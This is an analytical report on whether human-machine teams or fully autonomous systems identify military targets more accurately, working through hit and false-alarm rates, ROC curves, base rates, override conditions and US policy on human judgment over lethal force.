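# Do human-machine teams identify targets better than fully autonomous systems?

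## What is being compared: teams, autonomous systems and target identification

Target identification is the step in a military attack where a person or a machine works out what a detected object is and whether forces may attack it. The object may be an enemy, friendly or civilian vehicle, or a decoy. For most of history people did this by eye, and later with the help of radar and infrared cameras. Armed forces now also use automatic target recognition, software that detects and classifies possible targets in sensor data.

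A commander with target identification software can use its answers unchecked or have a person check them. Official policy and much engineering opinion favour human checking, partly for legal and moral reasons and partly on the belief that a supervised machine makes fewer mistakes. That belief is an empirical claim and could be false, though the legal and moral reasons may hold either way.

### Detecting, classifying and judging that an attack is allowed

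Target identification involves several judgments that can go wrong separately. Suppose a drone's infrared camera passes over a road at night. Detection means noticing that there is a vehicle-sized object on the road and not just a patch of warm ground. Classification means deciding what kind of object it is, such as a tracked, armoured vehicle that is probably a troop carrier. Someone then has to judge whether forces may attack it. That depends on facts the image may not show, such as whose carrier it is (both sides in a war may drive the same model), whether it is carrying wounded soldiers, or whether the crew is trying to surrender. Software can be excellent at detection and classification but have no information relevant to whether an attack is permitted.

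Nearly all the measured evidence concerns detection and classification. A volunteer in a laboratory looks for a target shape in a noisy picture, or a radiologist looks for a tumour in a scan, and the researchers know the correct answer. In combat simulations, participants also choose whether to shoot, but the designers usually let category alone decide whether shooting is permitted, so participants should shoot enemies and spare friends. The full legal judgment often has no agreed correct answer, because lawyers who look at the same real strike can disagree about it. Findings that a team or a machine is more accurate are therefore about identifying what an object is. They apply to whether an attack was permissible only to the extent that the object's category determines this.

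### Hits and false alarms

In a hypothetical test, a machine examines 1,000 objects, of which 100 are real targets. It flags 90 of the real ones as targets, so its hit rate, the share of real targets it flags, is 90% (medicine calls this sensitivity). It also flags 45 of the 900 other objects, so its false-alarm rate, the share of non-targets it flags, is 5%.

Both numbers are necessary, because anyone can reach a perfect hit rate by calling everything a target. Researchers therefore often add discriminability, or d′, which measures how well an observer separates targets from non-targets, regardless of how readily the observer calls something a target. A low false-alarm rate can still mean many wrong flags. In this example, a third of the flagged objects (45 of 135) are not targets, because only 10% of all the objects are real targets (the base rate).

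### The main team arrangements

In this report, a human-machine team is any arrangement in which a person and a machine both affect the identification of a given object. The common arrangements differ mainly in which objects the person sees and what happens if the person does nothing.

In a team where the machine gives **advice**, the person decides and treats the machine's output as one more thing to look at. For example, software like that used in Project Maven, the Pentagon's image-recognition programme, can draw boxes around possible vehicles in drone footage while an analyst watches the whole frame. The analyst can ignore a box or find a vehicle that the software missed. The team can therefore have lower rates of both false alarms and missed targets than the machine alone, but it can also do worse on both.

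In an **approval** arrangement, the machine proposes targets and nothing happens until a person agrees. If the person sees only the proposals, they can reject false alarms but cannot add targets the machine missed, so the team's hit rate cannot exceed the machine's. In the example above, the reviewer gets 135 flagged objects, of which 90 are real targets and 45 are false alarms. Suppose the reviewer rejects 30 of the false alarms but also mistakenly rejects 9 of the real targets. The false-alarm rate drops from 5% to 1.7%, and the hit rate from 90% to 81%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to strike a bus than to miss a rocket launcher.

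Human approval can also be superficial. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that it may not be enough to secure control, because AI shortens the time people have to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

Under a **veto** arrangement, the machine goes ahead unless a person stops it within a time limit. This suits defence against incoming missiles, where waiting for approval could take too long. A distracted or overloaded operator lets all the machine's identifications through, right or wrong, whereas the same operator would cause missed targets if the machine needed approval.

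**Referral.** A rule sends some cases to a person, typically those on which the machine's confidence score is low, and leaves the rest to the machine. Mary Cummings, an engineering professor, described one company's version at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018), in which the robot does the dull work and the human steps in when uncertainty is greatest. The weakness of referral is that the person never sees the mistakes the machine makes with high confidence.

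Military writers usually say "human in the loop" when a person must approve the system's action and "human on the loop" when a person can veto it. In practice, people confuse these labels. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complains that people routinely conflate semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and autonomous weapons. Cummings made a related complaint about numbered "levels of automation". Her students treated them as a design specification, although a single mission normally involves several levels for different tasks.

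A fully autonomous system identifies targets without a person reviewing individual identifications. People still shape the result by choosing the sensor, the training data, the search area and what counts as a target. A munition that circles over an area and dives at any enemy-type radar that switches on is autonomous in this sense, even though a person launched it. A missile that steers itself to a tank the gunner picked is not fully autonomous, because a person identified the target. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* describes such weapons as using autonomous functions against "human-identified targets".

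US policy leaves the choice between these arrangements largely open. The 2023 version of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". One of the people who revised it wrote in War on the Rocks, a defence-policy outlet, that the directive does not require a human in the loop at the tactical level. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that; it is unclear from public reporting whether the department met the September deadline. A Senate committee's draft defence bill from the same month would write the "appropriate levels" phrase into law and require that operators have the means to supervise and intervene, according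 to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

The directive also excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so it arguably does not cover software that only nominates targets. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the whole kill chain as a weapon system.

### Three baselines

To find out whether a team identifies targets better, a researcher needs to score the person alone, the machine alone, and the two together on the same objects under the same conditions. If the person alone gets 80 out of 100 objects right, the machine alone gets 92, and the team gets 88, the team does better than the person but worse than the machine.

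The team's accuracy of 88 is 8 points above the human's 80, so the team shows augmentation, which means it does better than the human alone. It is 4 points below the machine's 92, so the team does not show complementarity (some papers say "synergy"), which requires it to beat both the human alone and the machine alone. The scores of 80 and 88 are enough for an army deciding whether to give an operator the software, and they favor doing so. But an army choosing between the team and the software alone would be misled if it saw only those two scores, because the software is more accurate without the operator.

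Studies often don't report how well the machine performs alone, which is essential for comparing teams with fully autonomous systems. They were usually designed to test whether a tool helps the people who already do the job, and the machine's own score matters little for that purpose.

A team can score lower than its own machine if the operator's overrides spoil more answers than they correct. An override is a human decision that replaces the machine's answer on a single case. In this example, the machine classified 92 objects correctly and 8 incorrectly. The operator corrected 3 of the 8 errors but also overruled the machine on 7 objects that it had classified correctly, so the team got 92 + 3 − 7 = 88 right. The team's score shows only the net effect of the overrides.

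The 5 errors that the operator accepted are cases of automation bias, which means accepting wrong machine advice. For instance, the software labels a farm lorry loaded with pipes as a rocket launcher, and the operator approves. The 7 correct answers that the operator overruled are cases of algorithm aversion, which means rejecting correct machine advice. For instance, the software correctly flags a launcher under camouflage netting, but the operator dismisses it after seeing two false alarms that morning. Older US Army papers call automation bias "misuse" and algorithm aversion "disuse".

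"Bias" is a slightly unfair word for some of these cases, because an operator with no software might also have mistaken the lorry for a launcher. Separating the errors the machine caused from those the person would have made anyway requires the human-alone score. Training operators to avoid both accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice is also hard, because a warning to distrust the software may well make them reject more of both.

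### Two opposing expectations

Many people expect human-machine teams to outperform fully autonomous systems because people and machines make different mistakes. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who worked on autonomous-weapons policy at the Pentagon, gave the best-known military version of this argument in *Centaur Warfighting* (2016). He took the word "centaur" from chess, where a human playing with an engine had been able to beat an engine playing alone. He argued that a combined system can combine the precision and reliability of automation with the flexibility of human intelligence. He acknowledged that the centaur fails in some situations, such as when an engagement is too fast for a person to follow or jamming cuts the link to the operator.

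The steering committee of the National Academies workshop made a broader prediction, that the successful systems of the future would combine human and computer "as a team instead of simply replacing humans with automation". Cummings gave a reason at the same meeting. She ranked tasks from skills through rules and knowledge up to expertise, and argued that with good sensors the lower end can be straightforward to automate, while tasks that need expertise under high uncertainty are the hardest. In her examples from object recognition, a few pieces of tape on a stop sign could make a computer-vision system read it as a speed-limit sign, and changing a single pixel could alter how a system labelled an image. The tape would not fool most drivers. Recognition software has improved greatly since 2018, so these examples are dated, but the argument still holds if people and machines tend to misidentify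 different objects, so that one of the two usually has the right answer.

The opposite expectation is that a weaker judge who supervises a stronger one will add errors. This view is older and comes mostly from outside the military. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Paul Meehl reviewed research comparing clinicians with simple statistical formulas in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989). Clinicians who could see the formula's conclusion and override it tended to find too many exceptions, and they wrongly changed more conclusions than they rightly changed. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial process control, had argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that if engineers bring in a computer because human judgment is not good enough for a task, it is impossible for a human to judge whether the computer's decisions are acceptable. On this view, the problem grows as the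 machine improves, because the human has fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to wrongly change.

These expectations conflict less than they seem to, and the argument for each has a gap. In the first, different mistakes help only if the operator can tell whether the person or the machine is wrong about a given object. An operator who overrules the machine at random will mostly spoil correct answers, however different the two sets of errors are. The second argument tends to rely on average accuracy, but overrides improve the score when the person is right more often than the machine on the objects where the person steps in, and those may not be average objects. A machine that is right about 92 objects in 100 overall might be right about only 40 in 100 of those that an enemy has disguised to fool the software. A mediocre operator could improve on that by overruling the machine only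 on the disguised objects.

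## How the choice of error measure decides which system wins

The scores of 80, 92 and 88 in the earlier example count every correct answer equally, which a commander would not do. Two people who disagree about how much worse one kind of error is than the other can reasonably pick different systems from the same test results.

### A veto over 10,000 objects

Suppose software examines 10,000 objects in a district, of which 100 are hostile. It has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, so it finds 90 of the hostile objects, misses 10, and wrongly flags 198 of the 9,900 others. No one may attack any of the 288 flagged objects until a human reviewer approves it. The reviewer approves 95% of the flagged objects that are hostile and rejects 80% of those that are not.

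| | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Share of accepted targets that are real | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 90 | 10 | 198 | 31% | 97.9% |
| Machine plus human approval | 85.5 | 14.5 | 39.6 | 68% | 99.5% |
| A rule that nothing is ever a target | 0 | 100 | 0 | – | 99.0% |

The useless rule in the last row has a higher overall accuracy than the machine because 99% of the objects are not targets. The same happens with real data. *Decision Making with Machine Learning and ROC Curves* (Feng, Hong and colleagues, 2019) examines pregnancy check-ups in Henan, China, where doctors' risk ratings predicted birth defects with about 80% accuracy. Rating every pregnancy as low-risk would have been 95% accurate, because fewer than 5% of the births were abnormal.

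The choice between the machine alone and the team is harder. The reviewer removes 158.4 false alarms, which raises the share of accepted targets that are real from 31% to 68%, but also wrongly rejects 4.5 real targets, adding to the misses. That is about 35 false alarms removed for each real target lost, so the machine alone is better only if a miss does more than about 35 times as much harm as a false alarm. That is plausible in missile defence, where a miss might destroy a ship and a false alarm might waste an interceptor, but it is much harder to justify for strikes on vehicles in a town.

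A reviewer who can only approve or reject the machine's proposals can remove false alarms but cannot recover misses. Engineers can reduce the machine's misses by making it propose more objects, but a reviewer who wrongly rejects 5% of real targets will still lose 5 of the 100 even if the machine proposes everything. To recover the misses, someone has to search the 9,712 objects that the machine did not flag. A person who found half of the 10 missed targets and wrongly flagged only 1% of the non-targets would add 5 hits and 97 false alarms.

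Medical statisticians call the veto rule "believe the negative", since a "no" from either reader makes the result negative. Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics*, applied it to mammograms, with a machine clearing some images and radiologists reading the rest. On one set of 390 images, radiologists alone caught 76% of the cancers with a false-alarm rate of 23%. If a machine that caught 85% of the cancers had screened the images first, the false-alarm rate would have fallen to 12%, but only 70% of the cancers would have been caught. These figures are recalculated from old readings and assume that radiologists would judge images the same way after the machine had removed many of the healthy ones, which Mastrianni and colleagues consider unlikely.

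They also proved, for several standard models of how two readers' scores vary together, that this arrangement works best when the readers agree closely on the cancers but not on the healthy cases. In targeting, the ideal reviewer recognises the same launchers as the machine but doesn't mistake the same lorries for launchers.

### How the base rate moves the answer

The break-even figure of 35 depends heavily on how rare the targets are. Here are the same machine and the same reviewer at four base rates:

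| Share of objects that are hostile | Share of the machine's flags that are real | Cost of a miss, in false alarms, above which the machine alone is better |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4% | 355 |
| 1% | 31% | 35 |
| 10% | 83% | 3.2 |
| 50% | 98% | 0.36 |

When half the objects are hostile, the human reviewer has few false alarms to remove and many real targets that they could reject by mistake. Human approval is then better only if a false alarm is nearly three times as bad as a miss. When one object in a thousand is hostile, human approval is better under almost any plausible weighting of the two errors.

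Experiments often include a much higher proportion of targets than a patrol or surveillance flight would encounter. Bryant and Smith (2009), in *Impact of Uncertain Cues on Combat Identification Judgments*, describe a shooting simulation they ran for the Canadian defence research agency, with ten enemies and ten friends in each block of trials. A human check that helps when 50% of contacts are targets may hurt when only 1% are, or the reverse. The change is also probably harder to predict than the table suggests, because the table keeps the reviewer's habits fixed, whereas people become more willing to say "target" as targets become more common and less willing as they become rarer.

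### Thresholds, d′ and the ROC curve

Target recognition software usually gives each object a score for how much it looks like a target. Real targets tend to score higher than non-targets, but the scores overlap because some lorries look like launchers. The operator or engineer picks a threshold, and the software flags everything that scores above it. Raising the threshold leads to fewer false alarms but more missed targets, while lowering it does the opposite.

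Discriminability, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two hills, measured in standard deviations. It comes from the two error rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations above or below the middle of a bell curve. For the machine in the example, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(2%) is −2.05, so d′ is about 3.3. Guessing gives a d′ of 0. The formula assumes that both hills are bell-shaped and equally wide, which is often untrue of real scores.

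Moving the threshold changes both error rates but not d′. People have thresholds too. Bryant and Smith found that unreliable cues changed their volunteers' readiness to shoot, but the volunteers' d′ did not measurably change. Someone who looked only at hit rates might have concluded that the volunteers had become better or worse at telling friend from enemy.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. If one system's curve lies above another's everywhere, that system is better on that test. If the curves cross, the better system depends on how rare false alarms must be. Many studies summarise a curve by the area under it, but curves with quite different shapes can have the same area.

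The reviewer in the example adds skill as well as the caution that a stricter threshold could provide. The team's hit rate of 85.5% and false-alarm rate of 0.4% give a d′ of about 3.7, compared with 3.3 for the machine alone. If engineers raised the machine's threshold until it produced the same 39.6 false alarms as the team, it would find about 75 of the 100 targets (assuming bell-shaped score distributions), whereas the team finds 85.5. The reviewer can therefore tell targets from non-targets in cases where the machine can't. A reviewer who rejected 80% of proposals at random would also leave 39.6 false alarms, but only 18 hits.

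Yet the team's higher d′ doesn't make it the better choice for everyone. A commander who thinks a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm should still prefer the machine alone to this team. Feng and colleagues give the standard rule for choosing a threshold from costs, which is to flag an object when its probability of being a target exceeds

cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

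The software should flag anything with more than about a 3% chance of being a target if a miss is 35 times as bad as a false alarm, but the threshold should rise to 91% if a false alarm is ten times as bad as a miss.

### Comparing people with a machine's curve

Researchers often draw the machine's ROC curve and mark the people, or the team, as a single point. If the point lies below the curve, they conclude that the machine is better, because some threshold would give it more hits at the same false-alarm rate. Feng and colleagues show several ways this inference can go wrong.

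Averaging analysts' hit and false-alarm rates can make them look worse than a machine that is no better than they are. For example, suppose two analysts are exactly as good as a machine with a d′ of 2. One is cautious, with a 50% hit rate and a 2% false-alarm rate, and the other is eager, with a 98% hit rate and a 50% false-alarm rate. Both lie on the machine's curve of hit rate against false-alarm rate. Their average is a 74% hit rate with a 26% false-alarm rate, but the machine's hit rate at that false-alarm rate is 91%. The 17-point gap appears only because the analysts use different thresholds and the curve bends, so the average of their two points falls below it.

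This has probably affected well-known results. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer (2020), in *Docs are ROCs*, reanalysed a famous skin-cancer study in which the average of 22 dermatologists fell below the machine's curve. They fitted a curve to the dermatologists' results and got an area of 0.97, against 0.94 for the machine. Only 4 of the 22 were worse than the "average" dermatologist. The reanalysis casts doubt on the original impression that the dermatologists were worse, but it isn't strong evidence that they were better, because most of its data were read off published charts and fitting a whole curve to yes-or-no answers involves some extrapolation.

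An operator can also fall below the curve by sensibly weighing the harm each error would do, for example by demanding more certainty near a hospital than on an empty road. Feng and colleagues prove that varying the threshold in this way can put even a perfectly informed person below the best curve. The plot counts all false alarms equally, so the operator gets no credit for having fewer of them near the hospital.

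People may also have information the machine lacks, such as a radio report that a friendly convoy is late. Using it well and with a consistent threshold would put them above the machine's curve, but the averaging can hide that advantage if their thresholds vary.

The machine's curve can also overstate its performance. In use, the machine has one threshold, which someone chose before seeing the new data. *Definitions and Performance Measures*, a textbook chapter on automatic target recognition, cautions that a curve describes one test set and that no threshold is sure to give the same performance elsewhere. It is therefore fairer to fix the machine's threshold in advance, score the machine and the team on the same new objects, and compare the two resulting points.

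### What a single false-alarm rate leaves out

Real identification has more than two categories. Evaluators therefore use a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each true category and a column for each answer. This invented one covers 300 objects:

| True category | Answer: enemy | Answer: friend | Answer: civilian | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy | 84 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Friend | 6 | 80 | 2 | 12 |
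| Civilian | 2 | 1 | 92 | 5 |

The system is right about 256 of the 300 objects, or 85%. If the scorer drops the 25 objects it didn't answer, it is right about 93% of the rest. Which figure is fairer depends on what happens to those 25. If they are referred to a person, the team's score should include that person's answers. In a fully autonomous weapon that holds fire when unsure, the 8 enemies among them are misses.

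The 19 wrong answers aren't equally serious either. Eight could lead to an attack on friends or civilians, eight could let an enemy go, and three confuse friends with civilians, which wouldn't affect the decision whether to fire. The equal rows are unrealistic. In a district with 5,000 civilian vehicles and 5 friendly ones, the same error rates would produce 100 wrongly targeted civilian vehicles and, on average, 0.3 friendly ones.

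Some false alarms also do more harm than others. Hitting a decoy wastes a missile and may reveal the launcher's position. Bryant and Smith treat killing friends and killing neutrals as separate errors, "fratricide" and "neutricide". In the sources they collect, fratricide damages morale and makes units hesitant, while neutricide creates legal and political trouble and loses local support. Suppose two reviewers each let through 40 false alarms in the 10,000-object example. One lets through 38 decoys and 2 civilian cars, the other 8 decoys and 32 civilian cars. Both have the same false-alarm rate and, if their hit rates match, the same d′.

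Review time also changes the comparison. If the reviewer takes 30 seconds per proposal, 288 proposals take 2.4 hours, and some launchers will have driven away by then. If 10 of the 85.5 approvals come too late, the team has effectively lost 14.5 targets instead of 4.5, and the break-even cost ratio falls from 35 to about 11. A laboratory test that gives people unlimited time won't measure these losses.

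Rare disasters are the hardest errors to score. Suppose one false alarm in a thousand is an airliner, and that hitting it is as bad as 10,000 ordinary false alarms. The average false alarm is then 11 times as bad as an ordinary one. If the reviewer catches airliners as often as other false alarms, the break-even ratio rises from 35 to nearly 390 ordinary false alarms per miss, but it stays near 35 if the reviewer never catches them. The case for the reviewer could therefore depend entirely on a kind of error that, at the machine's 2% false-alarm rate, occurs once in 50,000 non-targets.

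Few tests are big enough to measure that. Even if a system makes no such error in 1,000 independent trials, the true rate could be as high as about 3 in 1,000 at the usual 95% confidence level. Kerekes (2008), writing about target detection in aerial and satellite imagery, urged caution in drawing conclusions from small samples, particularly because false-alarm rates in that field can be as low as one in a million.

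### How evaluators score target recognition

The 10,000-object example assumed that someone had counted the objects. In practice, evaluators of target recognition software start with images of terrain, and *Definitions and Performance Measures* describes the many choices they make before they can calculate a score. They first decide what counts as finding a target, such as whether the reported point must lie within a set distance of the true one. They then choose whether to count false alarms per image, per square kilometre, per hour or per million pixels. With video, one rock can trigger 30 false alarms in a second, and evaluators must decide whether to count one error or 30. Confirming a rate of 0.001 false alarms per square kilometre would require labelling every vehicle in an area nearly the size of Connecticut.

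Other conventions affect the comparison with people more directly:

- Evaluators may excuse the software for missing targets that are mostly hidden, under camouflage netting or impossible to see by eye. That is reasonable for checking a contract, but it removes some of the cases where a person with other information might help most.
- Objects can go into a "don't care" class that has no effect on the score. Whether the civilian version of a military truck belongs there, or counts as a false alarm, is up to the evaluator.
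- Testers sometimes plant "confusers", objects that resemble targets, and report separately how many the software rejects. They can also count detections of decoys, and cases where the software makes no decision.
- The "truth" in a field test is usually the opinion of image analysts, helped by records of where the vehicles were. A machine that disagrees with them loses points even when it is right.

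Turner (1995) argued in a US Air Force report that human operators and target recognition systems need common measures to be compared. Even then, the two may not be doing the same task. The software may receive 120 detailed frames a second while the person watches 30 coarser ones, and the person gets tired but also learns the test images. The ROC curve became the de facto standard for comparing algorithms, but Risko, Thompson and colleagues (2011), in *Redefining automatic target recognition (ATR) performance standards*, objected that it does not measure how well a system will generalise to new data.

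The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires test plans to include accuracy, precision (the share of flags that are real) and recall (the hit rate), plus measures tailored to the mission. Testers must also evaluate the consequences of errors and the human-machine team as a whole, including response time and how often the system behaves in unintended ways. They must keep one test set hidden from the developers. The manual does not require them to test a person working without the machine, or to score the machine and the team on the same objects, so a programme could follow it and still not learn whether the operator improves the machine's identifications.

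The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) argues that precision and recall are not equally important for most real missions, although F1, a common score that combines them, treats them as if they were. It also notes that developers can often improve a model's worst-case performance by giving up some average performance, which an average score would count as a loss. CNAS (2025), a Washington defence think tank, adds that technical measures may not track performance in operations at all.

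### Who should set the cost ratio

The Pentagon guidebook relies mainly on the people who will use the system to decide how much precision and recall matter. It says testers should verify that the developers' measures reflect those priorities, which will generally mean talking to warfighters and perhaps to "other communities". The case for this is strong, because how much harm a miss does depends on the mission, and a unit that expects rockets in the next ten minutes knows more about that than a software engineer does. If nobody asks the users, the engineers will still weight precision against recall, possibly by using F1 without noticing that it is a default.

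The argument against letting commanders set the threshold is that their units bear the two kinds of error unequally. Soldiers die when the system misses a launcher, whereas the victims of a false alarm are often civilians who have no say in the threshold. A unit under fire will tend to choose a threshold that protects itself, even if everyone in it is conscientious. On this view, lawyers and elected governments should at least set limits. The law already does so to some extent. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which most states but not the United States have ratified, requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Defenders of the commander's discretion can reply that a limit strict enough for a town could leave a ship unprotected against an incoming missile. That seems to be a reason to set different limits for different missions rather than to have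 none.

Researchers can put off deciding how much each kind of error costs by drawing the whole ROC curve, which Feng and colleagues say people do because the choice of costs is subjective and lacks consensus. An army has to decide, because a weapon needs a threshold. With a fully autonomous system, someone has to fix the cost ratio, or a rule for varying it, before the mission, so others can inspect it and object. A human reviewer applies an unwritten ratio that may drift with fear or fatigue, but the reviewer can also become stricter when an ambulance drives into view. Someone who mostly fears inconsistent decisions will see this as an argument for autonomy, while someone who mostly fears situations the designers didn't foresee will see it as an argument for review. A test that reports hits, misses and each kind of false alarm separately, along with the base rate, would let either of them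 apply their own costs to the results.

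## What theory says about when a human override adds accuracy

If all errors count equally, a commander can work out with a short formula whether an operator's overrides improve on the machine. Suppose the machine identifies a share a of objects correctly. The operator overrides a share h of those correct answers, which spoils them, and corrects a share w of the wrong ones. The team's accuracy is then

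a(1 − h) + (1 − a)w

The team beats the machine when the operator corrects more answers than they spoil, so (1 − a)w must be larger than ah. Rearranged, the condition is

w/h > a/(1 − a)

When a machine is 80% accurate, overrides add accuracy only if the operator is more than 4 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. The ratio must exceed 19 for a machine that is 95% accurate, and 99 for one that is 99% accurate. In the earlier example, the machine got 92 of 100 objects right, and the operator corrected 3 of the 8 errors (w = 38%) but spoiled 7 of the 92 correct answers (h = 7.6%). That ratio of about 5 would have improved the accuracy of an 80% machine, but this machine required a ratio above 11.5.

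In simpler terms, the condition is that more than half of the overrides must be right. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, proved that this is necessary and sufficient for overrides to add accuracy when the machine is more accurate than the operator and the team always keeps an answer they share. The condition doesn't depend on the operator's overall accuracy, so even a very good operator can lower the team's accuracy by overriding too freely.

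### Why the bar rises as the machine improves

A more accurate machine leaves fewer errors for an operator to correct, and it also makes each override less likely to be right. If a machine is right 99% of the time, the odds that it has identified an object correctly are 99 to 1 before the operator looks. An override is likely to add accuracy only if what the operator notices brings those odds below even.

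The table shows gains for one operator, who at first corrects half of the machine's errors and changes 5% of its right answers to wrong ones. Gains are in percentage points over the machine alone.

| Machine accuracy | w/h must exceed | Gain from a perfect operator | Gain if the operator's habits stay the same | Gain if the operator becomes ideally cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 20 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
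| 90% | 9 | 10 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 95% | 19 | 5 | −2.3 | 0.4 |
| 99% | 99 | 1 | −4.5 | 0.01 |

The last column assumes that the operator's ability to tell the machine's errors from its right answers stays the same (a d′ of about 1.6, with normally distributed evidence), but that the operator demands more certainty before overriding. With a 99% accurate machine, this operator should override about 4 objects in 10,000, for a net gain of one correct answer. That gain is too small to justify a shift of reviewers unless a mistake about that one object would be very serious, as it would be with an airliner.

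When errors have different costs, the threshold moves. For a reviewer who can only reject proposals, let p be the share of proposals that are real targets, w the share of false alarms the reviewer rejects and h the share of real targets they reject. The reviewer helps if

w/h > [p/(1 − p)] × (cost of a miss ÷ cost of a false alarm)

In the earlier example of 10,000 objects, p was 31%, w was 80% and h was 5%, which gives the break-even cost ratio of 35.

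Campagner and colleagues also checked their condition against seven sets of medical readings, in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw a machine's answer and then made a final decision. The team beat both the clinicians and the machine in three sets. In the other four, the machine was more accurate than the clinicians, and too few of the clinicians' overrides were right for the team to beat the machine. For knee scans, 46% of the overrides were right, and the team scored 77% while the machine scored 80%.

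Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong machine discourages people from correcting it. Their counts fit another explanation at least as well, which is that people too often overrode the machine when it was right. The radiologists reading knee scans ended up with the right answer on about two thirds of the machine's errors, slightly more than the doctors rating ulcerative colitis in one of the successful studies. But the radiologists got 20% of the machine's right answers wrong, against about 10% in the colitis study. Across the seven studies, this share was higher where the override failed to add accuracy (10% to 20%) than where it succeeded (5% to 11%), while the share of machine errors corrected overlapped a lot between the two groups. Seven studies with different tasks and mostly simulated machines can't settle which explanation is right.

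### A weak observer and a strong machine

The override formula takes h and w as given. Signal detection theory can predict how well a team could do from the d′ of each member. If the human's and the machine's errors are independent, and the team weights each one's evidence in proportion to its d′, then

team d′ = √(d′h² + d′m²)

where d′h is the human's and d′m the machine's. Take a human with a d′ of 1, who is right 69% of the time when half the objects are targets, and a machine with a d′ of 3, which is right 93% of the time. The ideal team has a d′ of √10, or about 3.16, and is right about 94% of the time. So even perfect teamwork adds only one percentage point.

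Imperfect teamwork easily loses that point. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, set out several simpler strategies as benchmarks for people working with a 93% accurate aid. Applied to this pair, they give:

| How the team decides | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Human alone | 69.1% |
| Machine alone | 93.3% |
| Ideal weighting of both sets of evidence | 94.3% |
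| Equal weighting of both sets of evidence | 92.1% |
| When they disagree, follow the machine 93% of the time | 91.7% |
| When they disagree, flip a coin | 81.2% |

Weighting the human and the machine equally gives a d′ of (1 + 3)/√2, or 2.83, which is below the machine's d′ of 3. Equal weighting beats the machine alone only if the human's d′ is more than about 41% of the machine's.

The ideal figure also requires the machine to show how strong its evidence is. Many aids only answer "target" or "no target". Robinson and Sorkin's contingent-criterion model (1985) describes how an operator should use such an answer. The operator still examines the object, but needs less evidence to call it a target after the machine has said "target", and more after it has said "no target". If p is the probability that the object is a target given the machine's answer, the best threshold lies

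ln[(1 − p)/p] ÷ d′h

standard deviations from the neutral point. For this pair the shift is 2.6 standard deviations in either direction, which is so large that the operator should hardly ever disagree with the machine. The equations in *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement published by the American Psychological Association, imply that the ideal operator would correct 1.6% of the machine's errors and spoil fewer than one in a thousand of its right answers. The net gain is about 3 objects in 10,000. Nearly all of the one-point gain from ideal teamwork therefore depends on the operator seeing, and properly using, the strength of the machine's evidence.

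A more skilled human, with a d′ of 2 (84% correct), raises the ideal weighted team's accuracy to 96.4%, three percentage points above the machine's.

### Errors that people and machines share

These figures assume independent errors, which is optimistic. A lorry carrying pipes looks like a rocket launcher to a person for some of the same reasons that it does to software. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, the ideal team's d′ becomes

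√[(d′h² + d′m² − 2ρ·d′h·d′m) ÷ (1 − ρ²)]

With the machine still at a d′ of 3, the ideal team scores as follows:

| Correlation of errors | Human with a d′ of 1 | Human with a d′ of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.3% | 96.4% |
| 0.1 | 93.8% | 95.8% |
| 0.2 | 93.5% | 95.2% |
| 0.33 | 93.3% | 94.4% |

The weaker human adds nothing to the ideal team when the correlation between the human's errors and the machine's equals the human's d′ divided by the machine's, which is one third here. Above that point the team improves again, but only by giving the human's opinion negative weight, using it to estimate how far their shared error has misled the machine. An army seems unlikely to adopt that procedure.

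A correlation of one third is realistic. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, had 145 people and five neural networks sort 4,800 distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bears, boats and ovens. They estimated a correlation of about 0.4 between a person and a network, compared with about 0.7 between two people or two networks, so the mistakes of people and networks differed but were still related. Mixed pairs beat both pairs of people and pairs of networks only within a fairly narrow range, where the person and the network were about equally accurate. This comparison doesn't directly show whether adding a person improves a single machine. The networks are also old, and newer software may share more or fewer errors with people.

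Independent errors matter most when targets are rare. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and a machine each catch 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from either one alone means only a 6.5% chance of disease, but if their errors are independent, flags from both mean an 83% chance. If the doctor instead flags half of the healthy people the machine has wrongly flagged, because the same shadow on the scan misleads both, two flags mean only a 9% chance. Approval of a strike by both an analyst and the software could be similarly weak evidence that the target is correct if both were looking at the same blurred outline.

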